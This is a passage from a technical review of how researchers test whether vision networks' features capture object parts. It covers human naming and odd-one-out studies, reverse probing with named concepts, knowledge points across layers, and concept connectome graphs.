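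For K = 4, replacing patches with regions closes about three quarters of the NMI gap between masked patch clustering and MPAE, without any training on birds, but only a third of the ARI gap. For K = 16, it closes between a third and two fifths of each gap. So patch clustering underestimates what the frozen features contain, but MPAE's scores can't measure those features directly, because its training also uses the pixels.

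MPAE is more useful for comparing frozen networks. On PartImageNet with K = 50, its developers tried CLIP and the encoder of Segment Anything, an earlier relative of SAM 3, in place of DINOv2. NMI was 55.1 with DINOv2, 33.2 with CLIP and 17.2 with Segment Anything. ARI was nearly the same with DINOv2 (73.3) and CLIP (72.9). The developers think DINOv2 did better because its features represent parts in finer detail, since CLIP learns by matching whole images with captions and Segment Anything learns from object boundaries.

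## Whether people and named concepts can describe the groups

NMI and ARI give credit only for distinctions that annotators have already made, so a group for the upper halves of wheels or for horses' cheeks adds little or nothing to the score. Such groups may still be coherent, and people may have good names for them. Researchers therefore also ask people to recognise or describe the groups, or they compare the groups with a much longer list of named concepts.

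*Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) gives the example of a group of baby photographs that a network had put together without labels. The most common ImageNet label in the group was "bassinet", so the group looked mixed when compared with ImageNet's classes, although anyone could see that the pictures all showed babies.

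That study grouped whole photographs, which limits what it can show about parts. A network can put pictures of cars together without separating the wheels from the doors. Of the five studies discussed here, only one clusters image regions. Two cluster whole photographs, one clusters filters, and one tests single patterns that a sparse autoencoder finds in patch features.

### Finding the odd segment out

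Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, cluster regions with a method called ACE, which looks for recurring image segments in one class at a time. They applied it to 100 ImageNet classes and Inception-V3, a convolutional classifier:

1. Take 50 photographs of a class, such as police vans, and divide each into superpixels three times, producing 15, 50 and 80 segments. The three sizes are meant to capture objects, parts and textures.
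2. Stretch each segment to the network's full input size, run it through the network on its own, and record the activations of a late intermediate layer. Ghorbani and colleagues chose this layer as a compromise, because earlier layers were better at matching textures and later ones at matching objects.
3. Run k-means on these activations and discard segments that lie far from their cluster's centre.
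4. Score each cluster's importance. The score is the share of the class's photographs for which the class output rises when the layer's activations move slightly towards those of the cluster.

Because the network sees each segment alone, the van's door can't affect the feature for its wheel. But the segment also loses its original size, proportions and surroundings, so its feature may differ from the one the same layer computes for a wheel on a van. ACE therefore tests how the network responds to isolated pieces of an image, which is a slightly different question from the one about region features.

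To check whether ACE's clusters were coherent, Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 participants sets of six images and asked which one didn't belong. After four practice questions, each person answered 15 questions about ACE's clusters and 15 about hand-labelled concepts. Participants picked the odd image 99 per cent of the time for ACE and 97 per cent for the hand-labelled concepts, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing.

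Both scores are so close to 100 per cent that the test can't rank the two sources. The test may also be easy to pass without any knowledge of parts. Five pieces of blue sky and one of asphalt would make an easy question, and clustering by average colour would also produce such groups. The questionnaire had no colour baseline, so the 99 per cent score shows that the clusters look uniform, but not how much the network contributed to this.

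In a second experiment, 30 participants compared four segments from one cluster with four random segments from the same class and chose the more meaningful set. They chose the segments from the cluster 95.6 per cent of the time. Each person then described the chosen set in one word. On average, about 56 per cent used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words accounted for 77 per cent of the answers.

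For parts, the words people choose matter more than how much they agree. In one question, 19 people named the whole object ("human" or "person") and 8 named a part ("face" or "head"). A cluster can therefore have a high naming score even though most people don't think of it as a part. The participants saw the photographs the segments came from, which may have encouraged them to name the object.

### Which segments are enough for a prediction

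A group can look coherent to people and still have no effect on the network's answer. Ghorbani and colleagues tested for this effect on 1,000 new photographs by assigning each segment to a cluster, then adding or removing the clusters in order of importance. The top five clusters were enough to recover roughly 80 per cent of the network's original accuracy. Removing them made the network misclassify more than 80 per cent of the photographs it had classified correctly.

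They also scattered segments from a class's four most important clusters over a blank image, which destroyed the object's arrangement. The network still classified more than 80 per cent of these images correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40 per cent for over half of the classes. Zebra skin and lionfish patterns worked particularly well. So for some classes, the network needs the right local patterns but not the right arrangement of parts.

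These results are good evidence that many of the clusters matter to the classifier, but they don't show that the clusters are parts. The most important cluster for basketballs was the players' jerseys, which appeared in 48 of the 50 training photographs that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected. People could easily name this cluster, and removing it could well change the prediction, but a jersey isn't part of a ball. The carousel clusters are closer to object parts, with separate clusters for lights, poles and seats. The lights mattered more than the seats.

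### Learning a group from ten examples

People asked to name a group may recognise it immediately but have no word for it, or may see the same thing and describe it differently. Laina and colleagues avoided this problem by treating people as classifiers. A participant sees ten photographs from a group and two new ones, and chooses which of the new ones belongs to the group. The share of correct answers is the group's coherence, and guessing gives 50 per cent.

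They tested two ResNet-50 networks, both trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. One network, SeLa, learns a division into 3,000 groups during training. The other, MoCo, learns only features, so they divided its features into 3,000 groups with k-means. To compare the groups with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they calculated

purity = 1 − H/ln 1000

where H is the entropy of the class labels within a group. If all the photographs share a label, purity is 1. A purity of 0.5 corresponds to an even mixture of 32 labels, since 32 is about the square root of 1,000. The table converts purity into such mixtures and gives the percentage of correct answers. "Random" means that the wrong photograph came from anywhere outside the group, and "similar" means that it came from the group with the nearest centre.

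| Purity | Equivalent number of equally common labels | SeLa, random | SeLa, similar | MoCo, random | MoCo, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 63–126 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 89.8 | 56.8 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 16–32 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 96.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4–8 | 98.0 | 65.3 | 100.0 | 63.5 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 1–2 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 99.2 | 74.8 |

Each percentage is based on ten groups, with 20 questions per group and three participants per question. The study had 25,829 participants across all its experiments.

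When the alternatives were random, people learned groups that mix 16 to 32 labels almost as well as ImageNet's own classes, on which they scored 99.0. A low match with existing labels is therefore poor evidence that a group is meaningless. Many of the dog groups followed fur, surroundings, activity or pose instead of breed. The two networks' groups also matched each other slightly better than either set matched ImageNet's labels (adjusted mutual information of 44.0, against 40.7 and 37.3).

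But the random test can be passed without knowing exactly what a group represents. If the group shows dogs on grass and the alternative is a teapot, a participant doesn't need to know whether the group is about dogs, grass or daylight. The "similar" test is much harder and can be too strict. Because there are three groups for every ImageNet class, one concept is often split across several groups, and a participant may understand a group but be unable to tell it from a similar one. Laina and colleagues warn against using the harder test alone for this reason. Some of the splits did make sense. For example, SeLa separated beach volleyball from indoor volleyball, a distinction absent from ImageNet's labels.

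The same test would work on image regions, provided the wrong answer comes from the same object, such as a door from the same car as the wheel. Wang and colleagues chose their negative examples this way.

### Replacing the examples with a description

To measure whether a group can be put into words, Laina and colleagues kept the pairs of new photographs but replaced the ten examples with a short description. A good description should let people pick the right photograph without having seen the group. The researchers limited each person to one such question per group per day so that no one could learn the group from the questions.

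When given descriptions of groups with a purity of 0.5 to 0.6, people answered correctly 94.3 per cent of the time for SeLa and 96.5 per cent for MoCo, close to their results with examples. For the most mixed SeLa groups, they did better with a description (84.2 per cent) than with examples (71.8 per cent). Some of the most mixed groups consisted of blurry or grainy pictures, and "low quality photo" conveys this more clearly than ten pictures of unrelated things.

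That result is a reason to be cautious about treating a good name as evidence that a group captures a meaningful object or part. Blurry regions look alike and can be named, but a group of them would not show whether the network's features capture wings.

An automatic captioning system described the groups nearly as well as people did, but it had trouble with groups based on appearance. It described a group that seemed to share a felt material as "tennis ball", and a group of black circles as "cup of coffee". The captions it had learned from mostly name objects and rarely mention textures or shapes. A person with a list of parts in mind could make the same kind of mistake.

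### When the question assumes a part

Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023), in *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, asked people about parts directly. They clustered the filters in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and ResNet-18 networks that tell cats from dogs. For each filter, they recorded the coordinates of the five patches that activated it most in each of 512 photographs, which gives 512 × 5 × 2 = 5,120 numbers. They put filters with similar lists of coordinates in the same cluster.

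This method groups the columns of the matrix used for deep feature factorization, in which each row is a position and each column is a filter. Each cluster contains filters that respond in the same places, whether or not they respond to the same visual pattern. K-means on region features groups the rows instead.

To display a cluster, the researchers switched off every filter outside it and covered part of a photograph. They measured how far this moved the photograph in a ranking of all the photographs by their "cat" or "dog" score. A larger change in rank meant that the covered area was more important. They repeated this with smaller and smaller patches and brightened the important areas.

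Twenty-four people from Brazil and France, 11 of them computer experts, took part. For each of six clusters per network, they looked at images of eight cats and eight dogs and reported which part of the animal was highlighted. They named 13 parts overall, but one or two received most of the votes for each cluster. Eyes and muzzles were the most common, and experts and non-experts agreed.

The agreement is less impressive than it sounds because the wording of the question implied that the bright area was a part of the animal. Someone who saw only a vague glow around the face still had to give an answer like "eyes" or "muzzle". Cats and dogs also have prominent faces, so people who are unsure are likely to make the same guess. A better study would let participants answer "no particular part" and include some pictures with randomly placed highlights.

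People also didn't always see the same part in both animals. For one VGG16 cluster, they saw eyes on the cats but muzzles and paws on the dogs. A semantic part should recur across instances, but this cluster's meaning seems to have changed with the class.

People could name a cluster differently depending on how it was displayed. In a related test, 12 people labelled pictures made with the new display and with LIME, an older method that also highlights important areas of an image. For one ResNet-18 cluster, they labelled the LIME pictures "muzzle" and "fur" in 20 per cent of cases each, and the new pictures "eyes" in 70 per cent. These percentages are rough because there were only ten photographs per cluster, but the filters were the same, so a difference this large can't come from the network.

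A check against bird annotations gave weaker results than the naming study. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues trained the same two architectures to separate sparrows from warblers in CUB-200-2011. For each cluster, they took the 100 photographs with the strongest responses and found the annotated part closest to the centre of the highlighted area. In VGG16, an average of 25 per cent of the highlights fell on the background. The two most common parts in a cluster together accounted for only 21 per cent.

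If the other 75 per cent had been spread evenly over 15 parts, any two parts would have accounted for 10 per cent, so the clusters showed a small preference. Choosing the two most common parts after seeing the results inflates that preference, but the dataset counts left and right wings, legs and eyes separately, which lowers the percentages. The centre of a highlight that covers both wings may also fall on the back. The comparison suggests that asking people to name a part can make a cluster look more specific than it is, but it doesn't prove the participants wrong, because birds and pets are different tasks.

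The pictures still contained information about the networks. The researchers trained another ResNet-18 on only 50 dark cats and 50 beige dogs, so that it could rely on colour. They showed participants its displays paired with those from the normally trained ResNet-18. In 77 per cent of answers, participants chose the normally trained network as the one that highlighted only areas important for telling cats from dogs.

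### Naming a feature and pointing to it

Describing a feature is a different task from predicting where it responds. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested people on the two separately in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, using six vision transformers. Two were trained on class labels. The other four were DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and CLIP and SigLIP, which both learn from images and text.

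For each network, they trained a sparse autoencoder instead of using clusters. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each patch feature as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They examined only the last layer and chose the dictionary entries that contributed most to ImageNet classification. The results therefore concern patterns in patch features, but they are only indirect evidence about middle layers and k-means groups.

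For each entry, participants saw a synthetic image designed to excite it, nine photographs that excite it strongly, and heatmaps of where it responds. They then either clicked where they expected the entry to respond in a new photograph (the pointing task) or wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 (the naming task). The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

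Colin and colleagues avoided two-way choices because people can reject the wrong answer by recognising what a feature is not about. In an earlier type of test, people saw some images that strongly excited a feature and some that hardly excited it, then chose which of two new images would excite it more. The researchers repeated this test with the strongly exciting images replaced by ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little about the feature. People should have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 for a vision transformer.

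Subtracting these baselines changes published comparisons. Earlier researchers had reported 83 per cent for the ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for the transformer, but the subtraction leaves 23 and about 26 points, which puts the transformer ahead. The coherence test of Laina and colleagues doesn't show people images from outside the group before they choose, so they can't use this exact shortcut, but they can still answer correctly by ruling out an obviously wrong photograph.

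The pointing score compares the clicked pixel with the rest of the heatmap. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m the share of pixels below the heatmap's average. The score is 0.5p/m if p is less than m, and 0.5 + 0.5(p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise. If m is 0.6, a click with p = 0.3 scores 0.25 and a click with p = 0.9 scores 0.875. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance.

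Clicking at random has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.5m rather than exactly 0.5. When m is 0.6, this is 0.45. For a feature that responds strongly in one small spot, m might be 0.8 and the expected score only 0.35, so the measure is slightly unfavourable to compact features.

The naming task has two measures. Plausibility is the average CLIP similarity between a description and crops from the nine example photographs. Agreement is the similarity between descriptions that different people gave for the same entry. The table shows the median for each network, with pointing scores multiplied by 100.

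| Network | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, class labels | 80.3 | .274 | .493 | 3.43 |
| Base-size transformer, class labels | 86 | .273 | .519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | .259 | .433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | .260 | .458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | .266 | .440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | .253 | .443 | 3.38 |

(Plausibility has a narrow range. Descriptions of unrelated features average .19, and the highest scores are around .35.)

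People were most confident about DINOv2, yet its features scored lowest for pointing and agreement and second lowest for plausibility. This is the clearest evidence here that people may name what they expect to see. A participant who sees nine photographs of birds may confidently write "bird's head" even if the feature responds to the background behind the head. Researchers who collected only names and confidence ratings would have ranked DINOv2 too highly.

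Networks that scored well on the pointing test usually scored well on the naming test too. Pointing scores correlated at .84 with plausibility and .82 with agreement, though these estimates are imprecise because there were only six networks. A single feature can still score well on one test and badly on the other. A glossy highlight may appear in predictable places without suggesting a name, and someone may correctly describe a feature as "bird" without knowing which area of the bird activates it. If a feature captures an object part, people should be able to both name the part and point to it. If they write "beak" but click all over the bird, they have probably recognised the object and guessed the part.

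The best predictor of both scores was how concentrated a feature's response was. Networks whose features responded in compact areas scored higher for pointing (rank correlation .91) and plausibility (.99), even though the pointing measure is slightly stricter for such features. Compactness makes a part easier to recognise, but parts that aren't compact, such as a snake's body or a pair of spread wings, could be at a disadvantage.

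These results can be reconciled with the clustering studies, in which DINOv2 separated annotated parts much better than CLIP did. K-means uses the whole feature vector, while Colin and colleagues asked about one dictionary entry at a time. A part could correspond to several diffuse entries that only identify it together, just as it could correspond to a pattern across several filters. Their selection of entries may also favour the networks trained on class labels, because the entries that matter most for classification in those networks are more likely to match familiar categories.

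### Predicting the group from named concepts

Human studies are slow, and comparing dozens of networks this way would be expensive. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, replaced the participants with a list of concepts and a simple prediction task:

1. Run every photograph through a frozen network and divide the features into K clusters with k-means.
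2. Label the photographs with as many concepts as possible. They combined ImageNet's 1,000 classes with more than 1,300 automatic labels for objects, scenes, materials, textures, colours and photographic style. Most of these came from expert models, which other researchers had trained on annotated data.
3. Train a linear model to predict a photograph's cluster from its list of concepts.
4. Test the model on photographs that it hasn't seen.

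If the concepts predict the cluster well, the network has grouped the photographs in a way that named concepts can describe. The features summarise whole photographs, so the published results don't test whether features capture object parts, although the calculation would work for any clusters.

The method estimates the mutual information between the cluster C and the concepts Y:

I(C,Y) = H(C) − H(C|Y)

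H(C) is easy to calculate from the sizes of the clusters. H(C|Y), the uncertainty that remains once we know the concepts, is not, because with thousands of concepts almost every photograph has its own combination. The linear model provides a way around this. For each photograph, it gives a probability q(C|Y) to the correct cluster, and its loss is the average of −log q(C|Y). If p is the true probability, then

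loss = H(C|Y) + average of log(p/q)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, and it can't be negative. The loss is therefore at least as large as H(C|Y), which gives

I(C,Y) ≥ H(C) − loss

With four clusters of equal size, identifying the cluster without any concepts takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A model with a loss of 0.5 bits leaves at most 0.5 bits unexplained, so the concepts explain at least 1.5 bits. A model that learned nothing would give each cluster a probability of 1/4, have a loss of 2 bits, and explain none.

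The bound holds for the average loss over all photographs. A model could memorise the answers for its training photographs and have a loss close to zero on them, which would make the concepts look far more informative than they are. Testing on new photographs avoids this.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may have missed a relationship that exists. For example, one cluster might contain red squares and blue circles, and another blue squares and red circles, all equally common. Colour and shape together determine the cluster, so they contain 1 bit of information about it. But a linear model can only add the separate effects of colour and shape, and neither helps by itself, so its loss would be 1 bit and the estimated information would be zero.

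### Keeping K fixed

The number of clusters limits how much information there is to explain. Four equal clusters contain 2 bits, and 1,000 contain almost 10. Splitting a cluster can raise the true mutual information between clusters and concepts but can't lower it.

If every photograph has its own cluster, knowing the cluster identifies the photograph and all its labels. The information is then at its maximum, even for an untrained network. A comparison between networks therefore has to use the same number of clusters, K.

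Laina and colleagues used 1,000 clusters for their main comparison and reported normalized scores. They also tried numbers of clusters from 500 to 3,000. From 1,000 upwards, the networks' ranking stayed mostly the same, although some networks gained more than others from extra clusters.

### Predicting concepts from features instead

Ordinary linear probing works in the opposite direction, training a linear model to predict a label, such as "red", from the frozen features. This is a good test of whether one concept is easy to read out, but it can miss clusters defined by combinations of concepts.

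Laina and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Here is a version with two-entry features:

| Cluster | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red squares | 0 | 0 |
| Blue squares | 0 | 1 |
| Blue circles | 1 | 0 |
| Red circles | 1 | 1 |

Entry 1 gives the shape, so a linear probe for "square" works perfectly. The red clusters lie at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the blue ones, and a linear probe for "red" fails. Each cluster still has a clear description, and reverse probing easily predicts the first one from the words "red" and "square". It failed on the clusters that mixed red squares with blue circles, but it works here because each combination of color and shape has its own cluster.

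The linear probe is the more relevant test when a classifier has to detect whether something is red, while reverse probing is more suitable for finding out what the groups in the feature space contain. For parts, a cluster might contain striped wings but not plain ones, and reverse probing could recognise it without requiring a single direction for "wing".

Scores from the two methods correlated strongly across networks, but the methods ranked the networks differently. Among ResNet-50 networks trained without labels, DINO tied for the highest linear-probe accuracy, at 75.30 per cent. MoCo-v3 had a lower probe accuracy, 74.60, but its normalized information was 71.45, compared with 68.73 for DINO. The vision transformer version of DINO reached 81.46.

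### What the expert models leave out

A transformer trained on class labels scored highest, at 94.36. Much of its lead comes from the test's list of concepts, which included ImageNet's classes. A network that learned to separate those 1,000 classes should form clusters that the class names can predict, so the higher score doesn't show that its features are more meaningful in general.

Adding other concepts revealed groups that ImageNet's labels miss. Two MoCo-v2 clusters contained French horns, and the linear model often confused them until its input also included whether a photograph showed a person. People would describe one of the clusters as someone playing the horn. Adding scene or material labels to the ImageNet classes raised the older MoCo network's score by about 2.9 points each, but raised MoCo-v3's by only 0.3 and 0.2.

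Expert models can lengthen the list of concepts, but they recognise only what their own annotators labelled, so the procedure still depends indirectly on human labels. If no expert was trained to recognise horses' cheeks, a cluster that captures them perfectly remains unexplained, whereas human participants could at least invent a phrase for it.

The experts also make mistakes, and the connection between labels and clusters may not hold for other photographs. When Laina and colleagues applied their linear models to ObjectNet, a harder collection of object photographs, the accuracy for MoCo-v2 fell from 40.3 to 12.7 per cent. Some concepts may have predicted clusters on ImageNet only because certain objects, scenes and materials tend to appear together there.

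The method's most serious limitation for research on parts is that it discards location. Some expert models outline objects or draw boxes around them, but Laina and colleagues kept only whether each thing appeared somewhere in the photograph. Such labels would be nearly useless for telling parts apart in clusters of image regions, because every region of a car photograph would have the same list of concepts, whether it showed a wheel, a window or the road.

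### A version for image regions

To test whether the features capture parts, one would cluster region features from a middle layer and label each region separately, using part masks or a collection such as Broden. The overlap scores do not show whether a group follows parts or only colour and position. Including each region's colour and its position on the object among the concepts would help tell these cases apart.

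Suppose a layer's features form eight equal clusters, so that identifying a region's cluster takes 3 bits. A linear model that predicts the cluster from the region's colour and position has a loss of 1.8 bits, so colour and position explain at least 1.2 bits. Adding part names to the inputs lowers the loss by 0.7 bits, to 1.1, and raises the total explained to at least 1.9 bits. If the loss had stayed at 1.8 bits, the names would have added nothing that this model could use.

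The 0.7 is an estimate, not a guaranteed minimum, because it is the difference between two lower bounds. The linear model may have missed some of what colour and position could explain, so a more flexible model might reduce the apparent contribution of the part names. Clusters that remain hard to predict could then go to human participants, who would try to pick out further examples from other regions of the same objects. They might recognise a horse's cheek, or find that the cluster has no consistent content.

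## Tracing regional features through layers and training

Most of the scores so far describe a single layer of a trained network. Comparing layers can show where a wheel pattern first appears and whether later layers use it. Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a network that researchers save during training, can show whether the network had to learn the pattern. A checkpoint from before training also provides the untrained baseline that most studies of parts leave out.

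However, the studies below traced evidence for a class, recurring image segments or the entries of learned dictionaries, none of which is quite the same as an object part. They didn't score parts against annotations at each layer and checkpoint.

### Giving each region a length and a direction

*Visualizing the Emergence of Intermediate Visual Patterns in DNNs* (Li, Wang and Zhang, 2021) reduces each regional feature of a convolutional classifier to a point in three-dimensional space. The point's distance from the origin shows how important the region is to the classification, and its direction shows which class the region favours. For example, a cat's head should lie far from the origin in the "cat" direction, and a piece of wall should lie near the origin.

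The method uses the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell curve for directions, to turn directions into probabilities. For a mean direction μ and a concentration κ, the density at a direction f is proportional to exp(κ cos(μ, f)). If κ is 0, all directions are equally likely. If κ is 2, the density at the mean direction is about 7.4 times as high as at right angles to it, and if κ is 5, it is about 148 times as high.

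The standard distribution ignores the length of a feature. Li and colleagues made κ increase with length, because noise changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. A sideways push of size 1 turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but a vector of length 10 by only 6. The probability that a projected region h belongs to class c is then

p(c|h) = π_c exp(κ cos(h, μ_c)) / Σ π_j exp(κ cos(h, μ_j))

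where π_c is how common the class is, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose six equally common classes lie along the positive and negative directions of three axes, and a region points exactly at one of them. With κ = 1, its probability for that class is .38. With κ = 2, it is .64, although the direction is the same.

The projection has to reflect what the network does, so Li and colleagues learned it from the network's outputs:

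1. Take the feature just before the network's last layer as a summary of the whole image. Learn a linear map to three dimensions, and a mean direction for each class, so that the formula reproduces the network's own class probabilities.
2. For each pair of images, calculate how similar the network's outputs are.
3. Learn another linear map for the region features of the layer under study. Match each region of one image with the most similar region of the other, and combine the matches into a similarity between the two images. Adjust the map until these similarities agree with the ones from step 2.
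4. While learning this map, also pull each region's direction towards that of its whole image, so that regions and images share the same class directions.

Some regions influence the output more than others, so steps 3 and 4 give each region a weight. Li and colleagues estimated the weights by matching the original features in a similar way. Within an image, the weights are never negative and add up to 1.

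They checked the whole-image projection by comparing the length of each point with the network's uncertainty about the image. The correlation ranged from −.84 to −.95 across five combinations of network and dataset, and was stronger than for the other projection methods they tried. For regions, length correlated with the estimated weight at .76 to .82, but this check is weaker because the weights helped shape the projection.

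### Counting knowledge points

Li and colleagues call a region feature a "knowledge point" if its probability for any class exceeds .4. A knowledge point is reliable if its most probable class is the image's true class. They limited each dataset to ten classes, so a region that favours no class has a probability of about .1 for each. A region with .5 for "cat" and .3 for "dog" is a knowledge point, but it is reliable only if the picture shows a cat.

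As a VGG-16 trained on Tiny ImageNet, both the total number of knowledge points and the number of reliable ones grew. The reliable share was higher in the last convolutional layer than in the middle layers. A ResNet-34 showed the same pattern. In high layers, the knowledge points were more likely to lie on the object than on the background.

The researchers then examined the regions that were reliable knowledge points in VGG-16's last convolutional layer and found that the same regions barely favoured any class in earlier layers. Some of this contrast comes from the selection, since regions chosen for a strong result at one layer tend to have weaker results at others. But the share of knowledge points that are reliable is also higher in late layers, and that finding doesn't depend on the selection.

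The total counts are harder to compare between layers. Li and colleagues resized every layer's output to the same grid, 14 by 14 for VGG-16, and scaled the projected features so that their average length was the same in each layer. This allows a single threshold for all layers, but length determines κ, and therefore how confident the probabilities can be. Every layer gets the same average length, no matter how much information its features carry about the classes overall.

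### What copying and attacking a network change

Distillation trains a student network to imitate a teacher network. Li and colleagues trained two VGG-16 students, one to match the teacher's last convolutional layer and the other to match its penultimate fully connected layer, close to the output. The students usually had fewer reliable knowledge points than the teacher, and the student trained to match the fully connected layer had far fewer than the other student. Two networks can therefore match closely near the output while their middle layers differ, so a part score from one may not hold for the other.

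The comparison lacks a network trained without a teacher, so it doesn't show that distillation is harmful. Cheng, Rao and colleagues (2020) had included such a network in *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*. They counted concepts differently, based on which pixel information a layer discards, and separated concepts on the object from those on the background. In the first fully connected layer of a VGG-16, they found 34.0 object concepts in the teacher, 29.6 in the student and 22.5 in the network without a teacher, which suggests that the student gained from distillation even though it didn't match its teacher.

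Li and colleagues also attacked a VGG-16 with image changes too small for people to notice, at most 1/255 of each pixel value's range. These changes mainly affected region features in high layers. Most of the regions that favoured the wrong class after the attack had not been important for the true class before it. When the attack made the network classify a dog as a cat, some important dog regions moved straight to the cat direction, others lost their dog evidence before gaining cat evidence, and others became unimportant. Some previously unimportant regions also became evidence for the cat class.

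The dog's ears and paws are still visible in the attacked picture. If the knowledge points move anyway, either the attack also disrupts the network's representation of parts, or knowledge points are something other than parts. Scoring clusters against part masks before and after the attack would help decide between them.

### Evidence for a class is not the same as a part

Knowledge points are attractive for judging middle layers because they require no part labels, but they measure how well a region predicts a class, and a region can predict a class without being an object part. The probabilities in the table below are invented, but the classes in the first three rows are among the ten that Li and colleagues used for Tiny ImageNet.

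| Region | Object part? | Most probable classes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water beside a lifeboat | No | Lifeboat .70 | Reliable knowledge point |
| Ear of a tabby cat | Yes | Cat .70 | Reliable knowledge point |
| Wheel of a sports car | Yes | School bus .48, sports car .45 | Unreliable knowledge point |
| Leg that looks the same in ten bird species | Yes | .10 for each species | Not counted |

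The wheel counts only because at most two of the ten classes have wheels. If a third class had them, the wheel's probability might split three ways, about .33 each. The wheel would then no longer count, even if the network represented wheels as well as before.

Parts shared between objects are therefore at a disadvantage, even though recurring across objects is part of what makes something a semantic part. A layer that responded the same way to cat ears and dog ears would be very good for finding ears, but its response to an ear would be poor evidence for "cat". The low scores in early and middle layers therefore don't necessarily mean that those layers fail to capture parts.

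The projection also removes differences between parts of the same object. Step 4 pulls the cat's ear, paw and tail towards the same direction, and three dimensions leave little room to keep them apart. Clustering the projected regions would probably recover cats and buses more easily than ears and wheels.

A further difficulty is that the receptive field of a high-layer position beside the cat can include the cat itself, so the position may strongly favour "cat" although the pixels directly beneath it show a wall. *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022) marks the foreground by annotation, which would at least make it possible to count the points outside the object.

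Knowledge points would be more useful alongside a part score than in place of one. If a cluster overlaps well with annotated ears but few of its regions are knowledge points, the network represents ears without relying on them much to tell these classes apart.

### Linking segments from layer to layer

A pattern that says little about the class at one layer may still contribute to a pattern in the next. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, measured such contributions. For one class at a time, they built a graph that links clusters of image segments in successive layers:

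1. Run 50 photographs of the class through a frozen network. In each photograph, divide the last chosen layer's activations into segments. Then divide each segment further using the activations of the chosen layer below, and continue down to the earliest one.
2. Run each segment through the network by itself, with everything around it blanked out, and average the activations. Within each layer, group the segments with k-means into 25 clusters and discard those with too few images.
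3. For each cluster, train a linear classifier to distinguish its segments from random images. The classifier gives a direction in the layer's feature space that represents the cluster.
4. To link an earlier cluster to a later one, take each segment of the later cluster and nudge the earlier layer's activations along the earlier cluster's direction. The strength of the link is the share of segments for which this brings the later activations closer to the later cluster's centre.

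If the nudge works for 45 of 50 segments, the link has a strength of 0.9. An unrelated direction should work about half the time, so Kowal and colleagues kept only links whose strengths differed significantly from those obtained with random images.

ACE had also clustered isolated segments, but it divided photographs by colour, whatever the layer. Its segments covered about 2 per cent of the image at all four layers of a ResNet-50. Kowal and colleagues' segments grew from 4.2 per cent at the first layer to 47.9 per cent at the last, roughly in step with the receptive fields. However, their method makes each segment by dividing a larger one from the layer above, so segments have to get smaller towards the early layers, and the direction of the trend isn't a finding about the network.

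The links are better evidence, since the researchers measured them separately from the segmentation. Clusters with stronger paths to the class output also tended to raise the class score more when the network saw only their segments. Subtracting a cluster's direction from the activations also reduced accuracy faster than subtracting a random direction. This second test is fairly easy to pass, because a cluster centre resembles the layer's typical activations much more than a random direction does, so subtracting it may lower accuracy whether or not the cluster is meaningful. A comparison with the centre of a cluster from another class would be a harder test.

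### What wheels and bird heads contribute to

In a VGG-16 graph for tow trucks, the eighth convolutional layer has one cluster of wheels and another of asphalt. Both feed a cluster in the ninth layer that Kowal and colleagues call "wheel on the road". The same network combines church roofs with sky to form "church roof with sky in the background".

Parts seem to appear in middle layers, but they don't always combine next into a larger part or a whole object. A wheel can merge with the road before it merges with the rest of the truck. This would be easy to miss in a detector score. At the fourth pooling layer, which follows the tenth convolutional layer, Wang and colleagues' best cluster detected car wheels with an AP of .92. A cluster that includes a strip of road could still score well, because any detection within 56 pixels of the annotated point counted as correct.

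Bird features also mix parts of the animal with its surroundings. For jays, a middle layer of GoogLeNet, another convolutional classifier, contains clusters of bird parts, tree branches and green background. The bird-part clusters build on colours and smaller parts from an earlier layer. The two bird clusters near the output, one for blue jays and one for other jays, draw on bird parts, branches and background. In a ResNet-18 trained on CUB-200-2011, the final bird clusters for the indigo bunting combine bird heads, branches and background.

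These examples rely on the researchers' descriptions of a few segments per cluster. No annotations show how many of the "bird head" segments contain heads, or how many heads the cluster misses. The top-down segmentation may also make the graphs look more orderly than the network is, because the wheel and the asphalt were cut from the same segment.

Most of the division into parts disappears by the last layer. With every layer included, the number of clusters per class peaked at around 20, about 30 to 40 per cent of the way through the network, and fell to about two at the end, usually the object and its background. VGG-16, the small convolutional network MobileNetV3 and the transformer MViT all followed this pattern. Since k-means started with 25 clusters, a peak of 20 is close to the maximum, and the middle layers may contain more groups than the method allowed. Segments that cover half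 the image also make a separate wheel cluster unlikely in the last layer.

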